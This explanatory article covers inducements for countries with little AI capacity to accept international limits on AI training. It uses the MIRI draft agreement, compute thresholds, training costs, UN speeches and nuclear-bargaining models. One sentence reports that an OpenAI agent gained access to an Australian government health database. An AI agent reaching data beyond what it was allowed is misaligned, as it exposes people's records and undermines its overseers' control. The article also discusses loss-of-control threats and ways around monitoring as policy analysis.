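# Inducements for states with small AI sectors to accept limits on AI development

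## Which states are meant, what they would be asked to give up, and why their consent matters

Researchers and campaign groups have drafted several international agreements that would limit the development of dangerous artificial intelligence (AI). Some would bind every country, including the great majority that build little AI today. An inducement is anything that an agreement's supporters offer or threaten to make joining better for a state than staying out. Supporters of arms control have offered technology, guaranteed supplies, money and protection against attack, and have threatened the loss of trade, most of all in the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. No treaty limiting AI development exists, so the evidence on inducements for one comes from older treaties, formal models, governments' statements and the deals over chips and data centers that governments are now making.

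### States with small AI sectors

A state with a small AI sector is a country with no company or laboratory near the forefront of general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that handle a wide range of tasks. Most such countries have low or middle incomes, but some are small and rich. A leading AI state is one that hosts developers of the most capable models, currently mainly the United States and China.

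The gap is clearest in hardware. Developers train and run general-purpose models on specialized chips, usually counted in equivalents of the H100, a data-center chip from the American company Nvidia. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to customs and production data in *Geopolitics of AI*, a running survey by the research group Epoch AI. All other countries share the remaining 18% or so, which would be about three million H100-equivalents if the same split holds for the whole stock. In an earlier Epoch AI count of computing clusters, from May 2025, even Germany, Japan and France had marginal shares, although they have long been strong in scientific supercomputing. Training is even more concentrated, with the United States and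 China accounting for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models in a chart that the writer Dror Poleg drew from Epoch's database of notable models.

A country can host a great many AI chips without training any leading model. Five American companies owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and some of it is located abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the Gulf states are advertising their energy and capital to attract developers. An agreement would need something from countries hosting chips that it would not need from countries without them.

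### Training compute and thresholds

To make a model, a developer runs large amounts of data through a network and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. More training compute has tended to yield more capable models, though this is only an observed regularity. Regulators can still use it as a practical basis for limits, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, while nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

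A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which an agreement monitors or forbids a training run. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the treaty proposals and found thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for extra duties on developers at the top of that range, while most of the treaty proposals start lower.

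### The MIRI draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete draft so far. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published it in November 2025. Its fifteen articles, with commentary, are meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to do it safely. Scher and colleagues think that could take decades. The draft is among the strictest proposals, so it gives a fair idea of the most that a small state might have to accept.

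The agreement's central rule bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a ceiling that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 already exceeded at about 3×10^24. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, a government must report each run in advance, with the code and the data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing. Runs below 10^22 need no permission. Post-training, the further training of a finished model, has a separate limit of 10^23 because 50 to 100 models had already passed the main ceiling by mid-2025. Many of these are open-weight models, whose parameters are public, so anyone with enough hardware can run them and no one can recall them. The agreement's technical body may grant exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

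The rule on hardware reaches further down. Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must stand in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Owners keep their chips and may go on running existing models on them. The number 16 comes from arithmetic. At favorable but realistic settings an H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, so sixteen of them perform about 1.6×10^16 and need roughly two years to reach the ban. Scher and colleagues give the times for larger groups as well:

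| H100-equivalent chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP (monitoring starts) | Time to 10^24 FLOP (ban starts) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | under 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days |

The draft also requires members to restrict research on making general-purpose training much more efficient, on spreading a training run over many unmonitored sites, and on improving the design and manufacture of AI chips. It does not restrict research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modeling.

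Little of this would stop anything that a country with no AI laboratory is doing now. The country would mostly give up options it has not yet used, such as building a national model or a chip industry of its own. Losing these options matters to a government that wants sovereign AI, meaning AI infrastructure or models under its own control. It matters more because AI is a dual-use technology, with both civilian uses and military or otherwise dangerous ones, and a limit aimed at the dangerous uses can also restrict civilian ones.

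The agreement gives power to an Executive Council, which starts with the United States and China as its only members and can admit others. The Council decides by consensus, appoints the head of the technical body and can amend the treaty itself, while other members can only recommend changes. In return, Council members pay the regular budget. A state that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment before it goes.

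Scher and colleagues list security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as benefits for the other states. They also count two features of the rules as incentives. Members may own and make AI chips under supervision without fear that other states will act against them, and chip sales carry a presumption of approval between members but of denial to a non-party, a state that has not joined. In a later post on countries outside the agreement, MIRI added technical help and cost-sharing for lower-income members.

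These offers are small compared with the obligations. None of the fifteen articles requires any member to supply chips, models or money to another, or to defend another against attack. Much of what the drafters call an incentive is permission to keep doing, under inspection, what a country can do today without it. This makes it hard to meet what economists call a participation condition, that a state be at least as well off inside the agreement as outside it. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition of the two powers to attract "nearly all other states, even if some are reluctant", because of the two powers' influence and because governments will come to understand the risk. Where that fails, they would turn to sanctions. The draft therefore relies partly on making states worse off if they stay outside, and partly on the assumption that governments will come to share the drafters' fears.

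### Whether a small state's refusal would matter

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has 191 parties, and it has survived the refusal of India, Pakistan and Israel to join and the departure of North Korea. Scher and colleagues do not think an AI agreement could survive such gaps in membership, because they believe a single superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. They estimate that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest country would reach the present frontier in perhaps a couple of years.

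Chips can move to a country that has not joined. Smugglers already use third countries to get around American export controls. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled to China through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents. Under the MIRI draft, China would enforce the limits and no longer buy smuggled chips, so this traffic would not necessarily continue. But even a hundred H100s, worth about $3 million at 2025 prices, could pass the draft's ceiling in four months, and the drafters admit that finding clusters below that size may be quite difficult.

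Researchers can move too, and a few departures could matter to a small program. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and that the people critical to frontier work number in the hundreds. MIRI adds that members might secretly place forbidden research in a country outside the agreement. It also says that firms there, free of compliance costs, could undercut firms inside the agreement and give those firms a reason to lobby against joining.

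Both problems get worse as training becomes more efficient. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed to reach a given level of capability about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that now needs 10^24 FLOP would need about 1.2×10^22 in four years. Sixteen H100s, the largest group that the draft leaves unmonitored, could train it in nine days. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, saved as much compute as about two years of ordinary progress. The draft's research restrictions are meant to stop the decline in required compute, but they bind only the countries that accept them.

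However, nearly every advanced AI chip depends on a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines used to print them, and two South Korean companies and one American company dominate the market for the memory they need. MIRI argues that if the two powers and their close allies controlled these firms' sales, no outside country could realistically make state-of-the-art AI hardware, and the chips already abroad would wear out or become obsolete. On this view, partial membership is enough. A holdout without chips could do little, and even the threefold yearly gain would matter less, since it reflects the work of a worldwide field whose two largest centers would have stopped. MIRI expects that a state with little compute would need many years of research to cancel the coalition's advantage.

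The same MIRI team has supplied most of both arguments and has not settled the matter. Barnett and Scher's (2025) research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, lists how international a halt must be, and how soon, among the questions still to answer. The two positions can be partly reconciled because they apply to different countries and different years. The Netherlands hosts no leading model developer, but the supply argument fails from the start without its consent. Countries with large data centers or busy chip traders come next, since controls on new chips do not cover the existing stock. A poor country with neither could probably stay out for some years at little risk to anyone. Its refusal would start to matter as the compute needed for a dangerous model fell, and by then the coalition would want inspectors on its territory. The draft requires members to open a suspected site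 within 24 hours, but a non-party owes no such access, so the coalition would have to rely on intelligence gathering, pressure or force.

### Diplomacy in late 2026

No government has a treaty of this kind to offer, but the United States and China have begun to talk. Fear of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for their leaders' September summit, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the summit produced a dialogue that would meet by November; "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The two governments committed to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to the official wording quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater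 Cooperation On AI* (2026). In mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in military decisions made with AI, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, found no account from either side of how this would work.

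None of these steps sets a binding limit on training, chips or research. Scher and colleagues outline a six-stage path to their agreement, with declarations and communication channels in the first two stages and negotiated limits starting in the third. Small states therefore have no agreement to sign yet, and the terms on which they might sign are still open.

The proposals contain only a few ideas about those terms. Scholefield and colleagues found joint research laboratories, restrictions on trade with countries that fail to meet the rules, and benefit sharing, which means deliberate efforts to give other countries access to AI's inputs, to AI systems or to the money AI earns. Arms control offers a longer list. In its oldest bargain, states accept restraint in exchange for civilian technology. In a similar bargain, they receive guaranteed supply so that they need not build their own production.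 For AI, the corresponding goods are chips, computing power and models, probably under conditional access, where the supplier delivers only while the recipient keeps agreed rules. Governments have also used payments and compensation, security guarantees, and exclusion and penalties for states that stay out. The last inducement is the agreement's own terms, which can include equal rules, a share in making them, and promises that a weaker state has reason to believe.

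## What limits would cost these states and why they object

Whether any of these inducements is large enough depends on the compliance cost of the agreement, which is everything a state gives up by keeping to its restrictions. A state with a small AI sector might have to stop current projects, give up future ones, and do without some uses of AI. Its government may also have political objections that are hard to quantify. Many governments voiced such objections at the United Nations in September 2026.

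### Continued use of AI

Most proposals don't restrict current uses of AI. Under the MIRI draft, hospitals, schools and companies could keep running any model that already exists. Inspectors would check whether a group of chips was training a new model or running an existing one. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips to do much of this checking, which would mean fewer inspections and more freedom for harmless applications.

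These states would still lose access to better general-purpose models, because nobody would train them, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues count the loss of beneficial capabilities among the draft's drawbacks. A country that hopes future models will make up for a shortage of doctors or teachers could lose more than a country that has enough of both.

The exemption for existing models also depends on timing. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt must come before anyone trains a dangerous system, because a later agreement would have to control how models are run as well as trained, which would require more invasive measures. They wrote this in November 2025, and the leading models have become far more capable since. If negotiations take several more years, small states may face limits on use too, and complying would then cost them much more.

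### National models that the ban would stop

The ban on large training runs would have a more immediate effect, because several countries outside the two leading AI states have already trained models above or near its ceiling. A simple formula gives a good estimate of a model's training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. For each token, the network performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more operations to work out how the parameter should change. That makes about six operations per parameter per token.

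Switzerland, a rich country with a small AI sector, has trained a model using more than six times the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models that Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center built with public funding. The larger model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6.3×10^24 FLOP. The team's more detailed estimate is 6.74×10^24.

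The same calculation works for other national and regional models whose developers have published their size. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state research center in Abu Dhabi, developed Falcon 180B. The Indian company Krutrim developed a model of the same name, and AI Singapore, a government program, developed SEA-LION for Southeast Asian languages.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Under the MIRI draft |
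|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B (Switzerland) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3×10^24 | Banned |
| Falcon 180B (UAE) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8×10^24 | Banned |
| Apertus 8B (Switzerland) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2×10^23 | Needs approval |
| Krutrim 7B (India) | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4×10^22 | Needs approval |
| SEA-LION 7B (Singapore) | 7 billion | 0.98 trillion | 4.1×10^22 | Needs approval |

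The draft applies to new training, so states could keep these models. But a government could not train a successor to Apertus 70B or Falcon 180B at the same scale. Even the smallest model in the table uses four times the compute at which monitoring starts, so a team repeating that training run would need American and Chinese approval.

A country could still train a smaller model or use less data. The ceiling would allow a model of about 11 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or one of 70 billion parameters trained on about 2.4 trillion tokens, a sixth of what was used for Apertus 70B. A country could also adapt a foreign open-weight model, but the draft's separate limit on further training would allow only about 240 billion tokens for a 70-billion-parameter model. That may be enough to improve the model's command of a local language.

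But adapting a foreign model would not meet every aim of a national project. The Apertus team wanted a model that many more language communities could use, so it trained on text in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the data in languages other than English. It also used only openly available data and excluded websites whose owners had refused AI crawlers, even when older collections contained their pages. Adaptation can add languages to a foreign model but cannot remove the data that the original developer used without permission.

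The amount of this work that a limit would stop depends heavily on the threshold. At 10^25 FLOP, the highest threshold that Scholefield and colleagues found in their review of treaty proposals, every model in the table would be legal. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody knows how much training compute makes a model dangerous, and they accept that negotiators could change the ceiling. Raising it tenfold would give up a good deal of their safety margin, because ten times as much compute is equivalent to about two years of progress at the threefold yearly gain in training efficiency.

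The same trend could reduce what small states give up. If the threefold yearly gain held, a model as capable as Apertus 70B would fit under the ceiling about 21 months after Apertus came out, or around the middle of 2027. But under the draft's research restrictions, a country that joined early would be limited to the efficiency gains researchers had made by then.

### The price of a banned run

Many poor states could afford a training run at the ceiling. If an H100 performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours. In mid-October 2026 customers were paying $2.74 an hour to rent an H100, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Renting the chips for the run would therefore cost between $1.9 million and $2.5 million. Scher and colleagues assume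 10^15 operations a second, which developers can reach with less precise arithmetic. At that speed, the run would cost about $760,000 at the lower price.

Real runs are less efficient than this. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that the main run of Apertus 70B took around 6 million chip-hours on chips closely related to the H100, or about 890,000 chip-hours per 10^24 FLOP, excluding failures and downtime. With overheads included, they estimate that a team could repeat the run in about 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours. At that efficiency and October's prices, a run at the ceiling would cost $3.6 million to $4.6 million, and repeating the Apertus 70B run would cost $24 million to $31 million.

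EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that H100 rents rose again in late November and that Nvidia's newer B200 was priced at $9.52 an hour. That is about three and a half times what customers paid for an H100 in October, so the B200 saves money only if it does more than three and a half times as much work per hour.

These sums cover only the chips for one successful run. Apertus had a core team of 17 people and several dozen other contributors. Its engineers had to find a driver fault that made performance unpredictable and a flaw in the Linux operating system that crashed machines. A poor country could rent the chips more easily than it could hire such a team. Even so, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would restrict projects that a science ministry or a development bank could fund, as well as the frontier projects that only a few companies can pay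 for. Governments with no hope of catching up with the leading AI states may therefore still see it as a real loss.

### Growth and exports that these states hope for

Most of these countries have no national AI model to stop developing, so their larger loss would be what they might have done later. Estimates of what AI could add to poorer economies vary enormously. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts the gain for Sub-Saharan Africa at about 4% over the next decade under the right conditions, according to a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). The same report cites a World Bank claim that AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in ten years if they close their gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills.

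Older figures are no more certain. *The Janus-Face of Innovation* (Muğurtay, 2024) cites a 2017 forecast by the consultancy PwC that AI would bring gains of up to $1.2 trillion, or 5.6% of GDP, to a group of economies that includes Africa and Oceania. PwC made that forecast well before modern chatbots. The paper also cites a United Nations estimate that Africa would receive only 10% of the prosperity that AI creates by 2030.

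A country needs electricity, connectivity and skills to use AI widely, but it doesn't need to train a model. A limit on training would reduce these gains only to the extent that they depend on better models than those available when the limit began, so a government cannot simply count the full figures as the cost of a treaty. The loss could be large if the World Bank's claim assumes much better models, but a halt would leave most of the IMF's 4% in place if that gain comes mostly from spreading existing tools.

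Some countries, particularly those with cheap electricity, also hope to export computing power. A developer can rent a data center thousands of miles away, so a poor country might sell computation instead of gas or coal. Investors have taken this idea seriously. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank working paper (Lokshin, 2026), mentions a $4 billion project to install 50,000 AI chips in Armenia and a $25 billion data center complex that OpenAI has proposed for Argentina.

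Lokshin built a trade model to find which countries could compete. In the model, each country produces computation from electricity, hardware and data centers, up to a capacity limit. Buyers pay more when a supplier is far away, because of network delay, and they also pay a premium when they distrust the supplier's government. He fitted the model to 85 countries after correcting for energy subsidies, which make some countries look cheaper than they are.

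Cheap power has been a weak advantage. Hardware makes up about 90% of the cost of computation and sells at world prices, so production costs differ by only 12% to 20% between countries. Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer in the model, yet it has 5 megawatts of data center capacity and almost no foreign investment in the sector. Malaysia, India and Brazil, which attract the most investment among developing economies, rank in the middle on cost.

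Trust and finance decide the outcome instead. When Lokshin accounted for buyers' distrust, developing countries' potential exports to the rich countries of the OECD almost disappeared. High borrowing costs have a similar effect. A local operator that pays ten percentage points more for capital than a large Western cloud company spends $0.29 more per chip-hour, which is about a tenth of October's rental price and four times the difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers.

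For most poor countries, a limit on AI development would rule out an export industry they were unlikely to build anyway. Countries with large projects under way have more to lose. The MIRI draft would let Armenia keep its chips and sell access to them for running existing models, but the whole site would need continuous monitoring, and demand for large training runs would disappear. If each of Armenia's 50,000 chips matched an H100, they could reach the draft's ceiling on training compute in under six hours.

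Some economists think poorer states should not try to build AI industries. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, points out that public debt is already high across much of the developing world and that governments often measure the full cost of AI industrial policy poorly. He recommends improving governance and creating conditions in which businesses can use AI productively. On this view, these states would lose little from a ban on training, and some might even avoid a bad investment.

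This is a good argument against a $4 billion state-funded data center, but a weaker one against a language model that costs a few million dollars. It also relies on AI being an ordinary product that a country can safely buy from abroad, and many governments do not think it is.

### Dependence on foreign suppliers

The governments' own statements come mainly from the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, where 128 of 194 speakers raised AI, up from five four years earlier. The Security Council also met on AI on September 23. This was its first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable systems, including the possible loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Neither body was considering a proposed ban, so the speeches show governments' general attitudes more than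 their likely response to a particular treaty.

The Democratic Republic of the Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Council that developing countries must not become "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" (Dunya News). India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, went further in the General Assembly, defending "the right of each nation" to shape its own AI sector by developing its own models (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). A ceiling on training compute conflicts directly with such a right, at least for larger models.

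*Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) says governments want sovereign AI for national security, economic growth and systems that suit their languages and cultures. It traces all three motives to dependence, since a government cannot fully protect its data or keep the economic value of AI if foreigners own or run the systems. Few countries avoid this dependence. By one count the paper cites, Nvidia alone supplied the chips for 52% of the AI infrastructure projects that researchers tracked worldwide.

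Price does not always make buying AI from abroad more attractive. Muğurtay notes that people in poorer countries do much of the low-paid work of labeling data for AI companies, but pay the same subscription as everyone else to use the advanced versions. Chinese models are cheaper, but a cheap model can reflect its maker's politics. His example is DeepSeek, which either refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests or repeats the Chinese government's position. For a government that worries about this, buying AI from abroad is a poor substitute for having its own model.

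India and the United Arab Emirates have tried harder than most countries to reduce their dependence, and both have found that they need partners. In February 2026 they agreed that G42, an Emirati state-owned technology group, would work with an Emirati university and the American chip company Cerebras to install a supercomputer in India. The money is Emirati, the chips are American, and the machine is governed by Indian rules that keep its data in the country. Joshi concludes that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most nations, and recommends that a country accept some foreign parts but keep control over how it uses them.

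If she is right, most states could not have achieved the independence that a limit on training would deny them. But the limit would still restrict the middle course. The new Indian machine is rated at 8 exaflops, or 8×10^18 operations a second. Even at a third of that speed, it would reach the MIRI draft's ceiling in less than five days. India could still use it, under inspection, for smaller training runs and existing models, but would lose much of the freedom that the deal was meant to provide.

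A training ban would also make the choice of supplier more important. A country that cannot train a replacement model has to rely on either open-weight models or services that a foreign company can withdraw. Open-weight models reduce this risk, but they would gradually become outdated in fields where knowledge keeps changing.

### Security

Some governments worry more about what rivals could do with AI than about its price. Pakistan's deputy prime minister and foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, described AI to the Security Council as a force multiplier opening a new chapter of modern warfare, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). He wanted restraint and confidence-building measures for military AI, and human control over how quickly the technology develops. Pakistan's security concerns are thus partly a reason to accept limits.

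A state has reason to refuse limits if a rival keeps capabilities that the state itself must give up. A compute threshold applies to friendly and hostile countries alike, but they start from different positions. A military that already has strong models could keep running them, while its neighbor could not train an equivalent. The neighbor might find an open-weight model that was good enough, but it would be less sure how the model had been built and whether it contained hidden weaknesses.

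Inspection is another concern. Joshi lists protecting sensitive national data from foreign control among the main motives for sovereign AI. Under the MIRI draft, a state that wanted to train a medium-sized model on such data would have to show the data and code to the United States and China. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. A small state would also have to open its sites to both powers without gaining comparable access to theirs, while the two powers could inspect each other.

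### A permanent division into haves and have-nots

Dar also told the Council that Pakistan took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." He warned that if a few countries set the pace and used restrictions to hold others back, existing divisions would widen and a safety agenda could become a strategy of technological exclusion.

Other leaders expressed the same fear without mentioning a slowdown. Judith Suminwa Tuluka, the Congolese prime minister, said in the General Assembly, "The digital divide cannot become an intelligence divide." Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, used almost the same image and asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. Jahangir and Hendrix found such requests from governments across Africa and Asia.

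The MIRI draft's ceilings apply to the United States and China as well, so it is not overt gatekeeping. Their companies would lose far more current business than anyone else's. But the draft would also preserve each country's position when the limits began. American and Chinese companies could keep running models trained far above the ceiling, on most of the world's chips, while a latecomer could not legally train a model on the same scale until the agreement relaxed its limits. Since the halt would have no fixed end, a latecomer could not know when that would happen.

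Open-weight models make this division less sharp. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, trained with about 4×10^24 and 5×10^24 FLOP, are above the ceiling, and any country with enough hardware can run them. A gap remains between these models and the strongest ones, which companies keep on their own servers. The parties would have to negotiate how much of that gap a leader's offer of access could close.

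A few governments object to early limits of any kind. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, speaking for President Bola Tinubu, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He acknowledged that AI could be used in war but stressed how it could help health care, farming and education. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate AI preemptively and argued that government control gives some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create".

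Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, holds a milder version of this view. He told a conference in Shanghai in July that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning" (Chen 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). He thought countries should first be able to take part in the AI economy. This makes sense if the main dangers come from careless use within a country, since a country with little AI has little to regulate. It does not address the case for a global halt, which rests on dangers that would cross borders before most countries had an AI economy.

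These states would need different inducements. Pakistan and Bangladesh say they want access and fair treatment, and a leading AI state could offer both. Nigeria, in its statement, rejects the reasoning behind the limits. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary sees every restriction as a pure loss, and it may suspect that a state offering money or chips has something to hide. President Trump expressed a similar view in the same month, when he called concerns about AI risk a "hoax".

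### Rules written without them

Governments also object to how the rules are made, even when they might accept the content. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, asked for "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape", because AI will affect every state. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said that "Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules". At the Security Council, Wagner rejected standards that developing countries receive without properly taking part in writing them, and Dar said that decisions could not be left to "a handful of companies or capitals".

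The MIRI draft gives control to a council of the two powers, which is almost exactly what these states oppose. Scher and colleagues defend this on the grounds that it reflects where power over AI lies and lets the agreement adapt quickly. Speed may well be necessary in a field that changes this fast, but a government that wants a say in decisions will see the arrangement as a further disadvantage, whatever the limits are.

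Some of these states have minerals to bargain with. Suminwa linked AI infrastructure to her country's critical minerals, including cobalt, and Lamola linked it to Africa's mineral wealth, which he wants the continent to process itself. Neither threatened to withhold supplies, but both seemed to be reminding richer countries that AI hardware depends on materials from places that have no say in AI policy.

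Several governments want the United Nations to write the rules. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI, and Dar wanted open forums with universal participation. Small states that want universal rules face opposition from the United States, a leading AI state that does not want any global body to make them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation.

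Some governments support a wider process that includes limits. Finland and Norway launched an appeal on September 21 for independent testing of frontier models before release, common standards and work toward an international institution. According to the Norwegian government, 22 leaders backed it at launch. Testing before release is a far weaker limit than a ban on large training runs, and it would place almost no burden on a country without a frontier developer.

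### What they could gain from limits on everyone

There is a good case that limits would benefit small states themselves, although the objections so far treat them as a sacrifice for others. A country that cannot win a race to build superintelligence is unlikely to enjoy the winner's power, but it faces the same dangers as everyone else. Under a limit that binds every country, it would give up a small chance of success and gain protection from the consequences of someone else's success or failure.

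Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, made part of this argument to the Security Council. He said that no country can contain the risks of frontier AI alone and named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as the main threats, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government database of health statistics. Australia hosts no leading AI developer, so it had no direct control over how the agent was built.

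Concentration of power may be the most persuasive of these threats for governments that doubt the more extreme scenarios. Scher and colleagues argue that even a superintelligence that did what its makers wanted could give them unrivaled economic and military power, and that perhaps one to ten people would control it. The gatekeeping Pakistan fears would then be much stronger than any treaty could make it. A government that wants to avoid a permanent class of have-nots could reasonably prefer a halt, even on unequal starting terms, to a race it is sure to lose.

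The argument assumes that the winner of the race would keep most of the gains, but many poorer governments hope that competition will keep bringing them cheap and powerful AI, which they would lose under a halt. It also works only if the limits hold back the leading AI states. If those states exempted themselves or evaded inspection, small states would bear the restrictions and still face the dangers. Dar objected to this kind of arrangement, in which a few set the pace and others are held back, so his position is closer to the case for universal limits than it first appears.

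Even a government that accepts the whole argument for limits and has a strong interest in the agreement's success may still decline to join. It would get most of the protection once the United States and China stopped, whether or not it signed, and by staying out it would avoid the inspections and keep its options open.

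## How large an inducement has to be

To bring a state into an agreement, an inducement has to outweigh what its government would gain by staying out. Political scientists have tried to work out how large it must be, mostly by studying nuclear weapons. Their models simplify a great deal, but they help explain why some states need much larger inducements than others, and why a weak state can often demand only a little.

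### The price of joining

In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, Verdier (2008) treats the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) as a contract in which the nuclear powers act as a single buyer of other states' restraint. Each of the other states has one local rival. A state that builds nuclear weapons when its rival does not spends c on them and gains influence worth z. If only the rival arms, the state loses z. If both arm, each spends c and neither gains influence. When z is larger than c, the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by arming, whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither armed.

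The buyer can offer a payment, a, to a state that joins, and can threaten a penalty, δ, against a state that stays out. The payment can be anything the state values, such as technology or protection. If the rival has joined, a state that also joins and keeps the rules receives a, while a state that stays out and arms receives z − c − δ. It therefore joins if

a ≥ z − c − δ

The condition is the same if the rival has armed. The buyer must pay more when weapons would bring a state more influence, and less when they are expensive to build or the penalty for staying out is severe.

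A state might also sign, take the payment and arm in secret. Suppose that inspectors miss a cheat with probability q, and that a state they catch loses the payment and suffers a penalty, s. Cheating then brings z − c for certain, the payment with probability q and the penalty with probability 1 − q. A member keeps the rules if

a ≥ (z − c)/(1 − q) − s

Weak inspections make this condition much harder to meet. A state with z = 5, c = 2 and δ = 1 needs a payment of 2 to join. If inspectors catch all cheating, a penalty of 1 is enough to deter it. If they miss half of all cheating, the penalty has to be 4, and if they miss nine-tenths, it has to be 28.

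Verdier also found that a harsher penalty for staying out calls for a harsher penalty for cheating. The threat of exclusion brings in states that would otherwise have refused, and these reluctant members have more to gain by cheating. In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues propose sanctions on states that refuse to join. A coalition built this way needs better inspections or heavier penalties for cheating than one whose members joined willingly.

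### One offer for everyone or separate deals

A small example shows how much the form of the offer matters. Suppose arming costs c = 2, the penalty for staying out is δ = 1, and three states differ only in what they would gain by arming.

| State | Gain from arming (z) | z − c − δ | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cost | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Middle | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| High-cost | 12 | 9 | 9 |

A treaty that makes the same offer to all three states has to satisfy the high-cost state, so it pays each of them 9, or 27 in all. Separate offers would cost 11. The difference of 16 goes to states that would have joined for less. *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, a later paper by Thompson and Verdier, calls this the member surplus.

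Separate deals take more negotiating, however. If each agreement costs 3 to negotiate and maintain, the single treaty costs 30 in total and three separate deals cost 20. The buyer can reduce the total to 19 by combining a treaty that pays 2 to each of the first two states with a bilateral deal for the high-cost state. Payments then come to 13, and negotiating and maintaining the two agreements costs 6.

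The high-cost state accounts for most of that total. A treaty with only the other two would cost 7, so including the high-cost state adds 12. If its restraint is worth only 8 to the buyer, and punishing it would cost less than 4, the buyer is better off leaving it out and punishing it.

Verdier derives this three-part pattern for the nuclear regime as a whole. States with low compliance costs join on the treaty's terms alone. States with intermediate costs also need a bilateral deal. The buyer leaves out the states with the highest costs and penalizes them.

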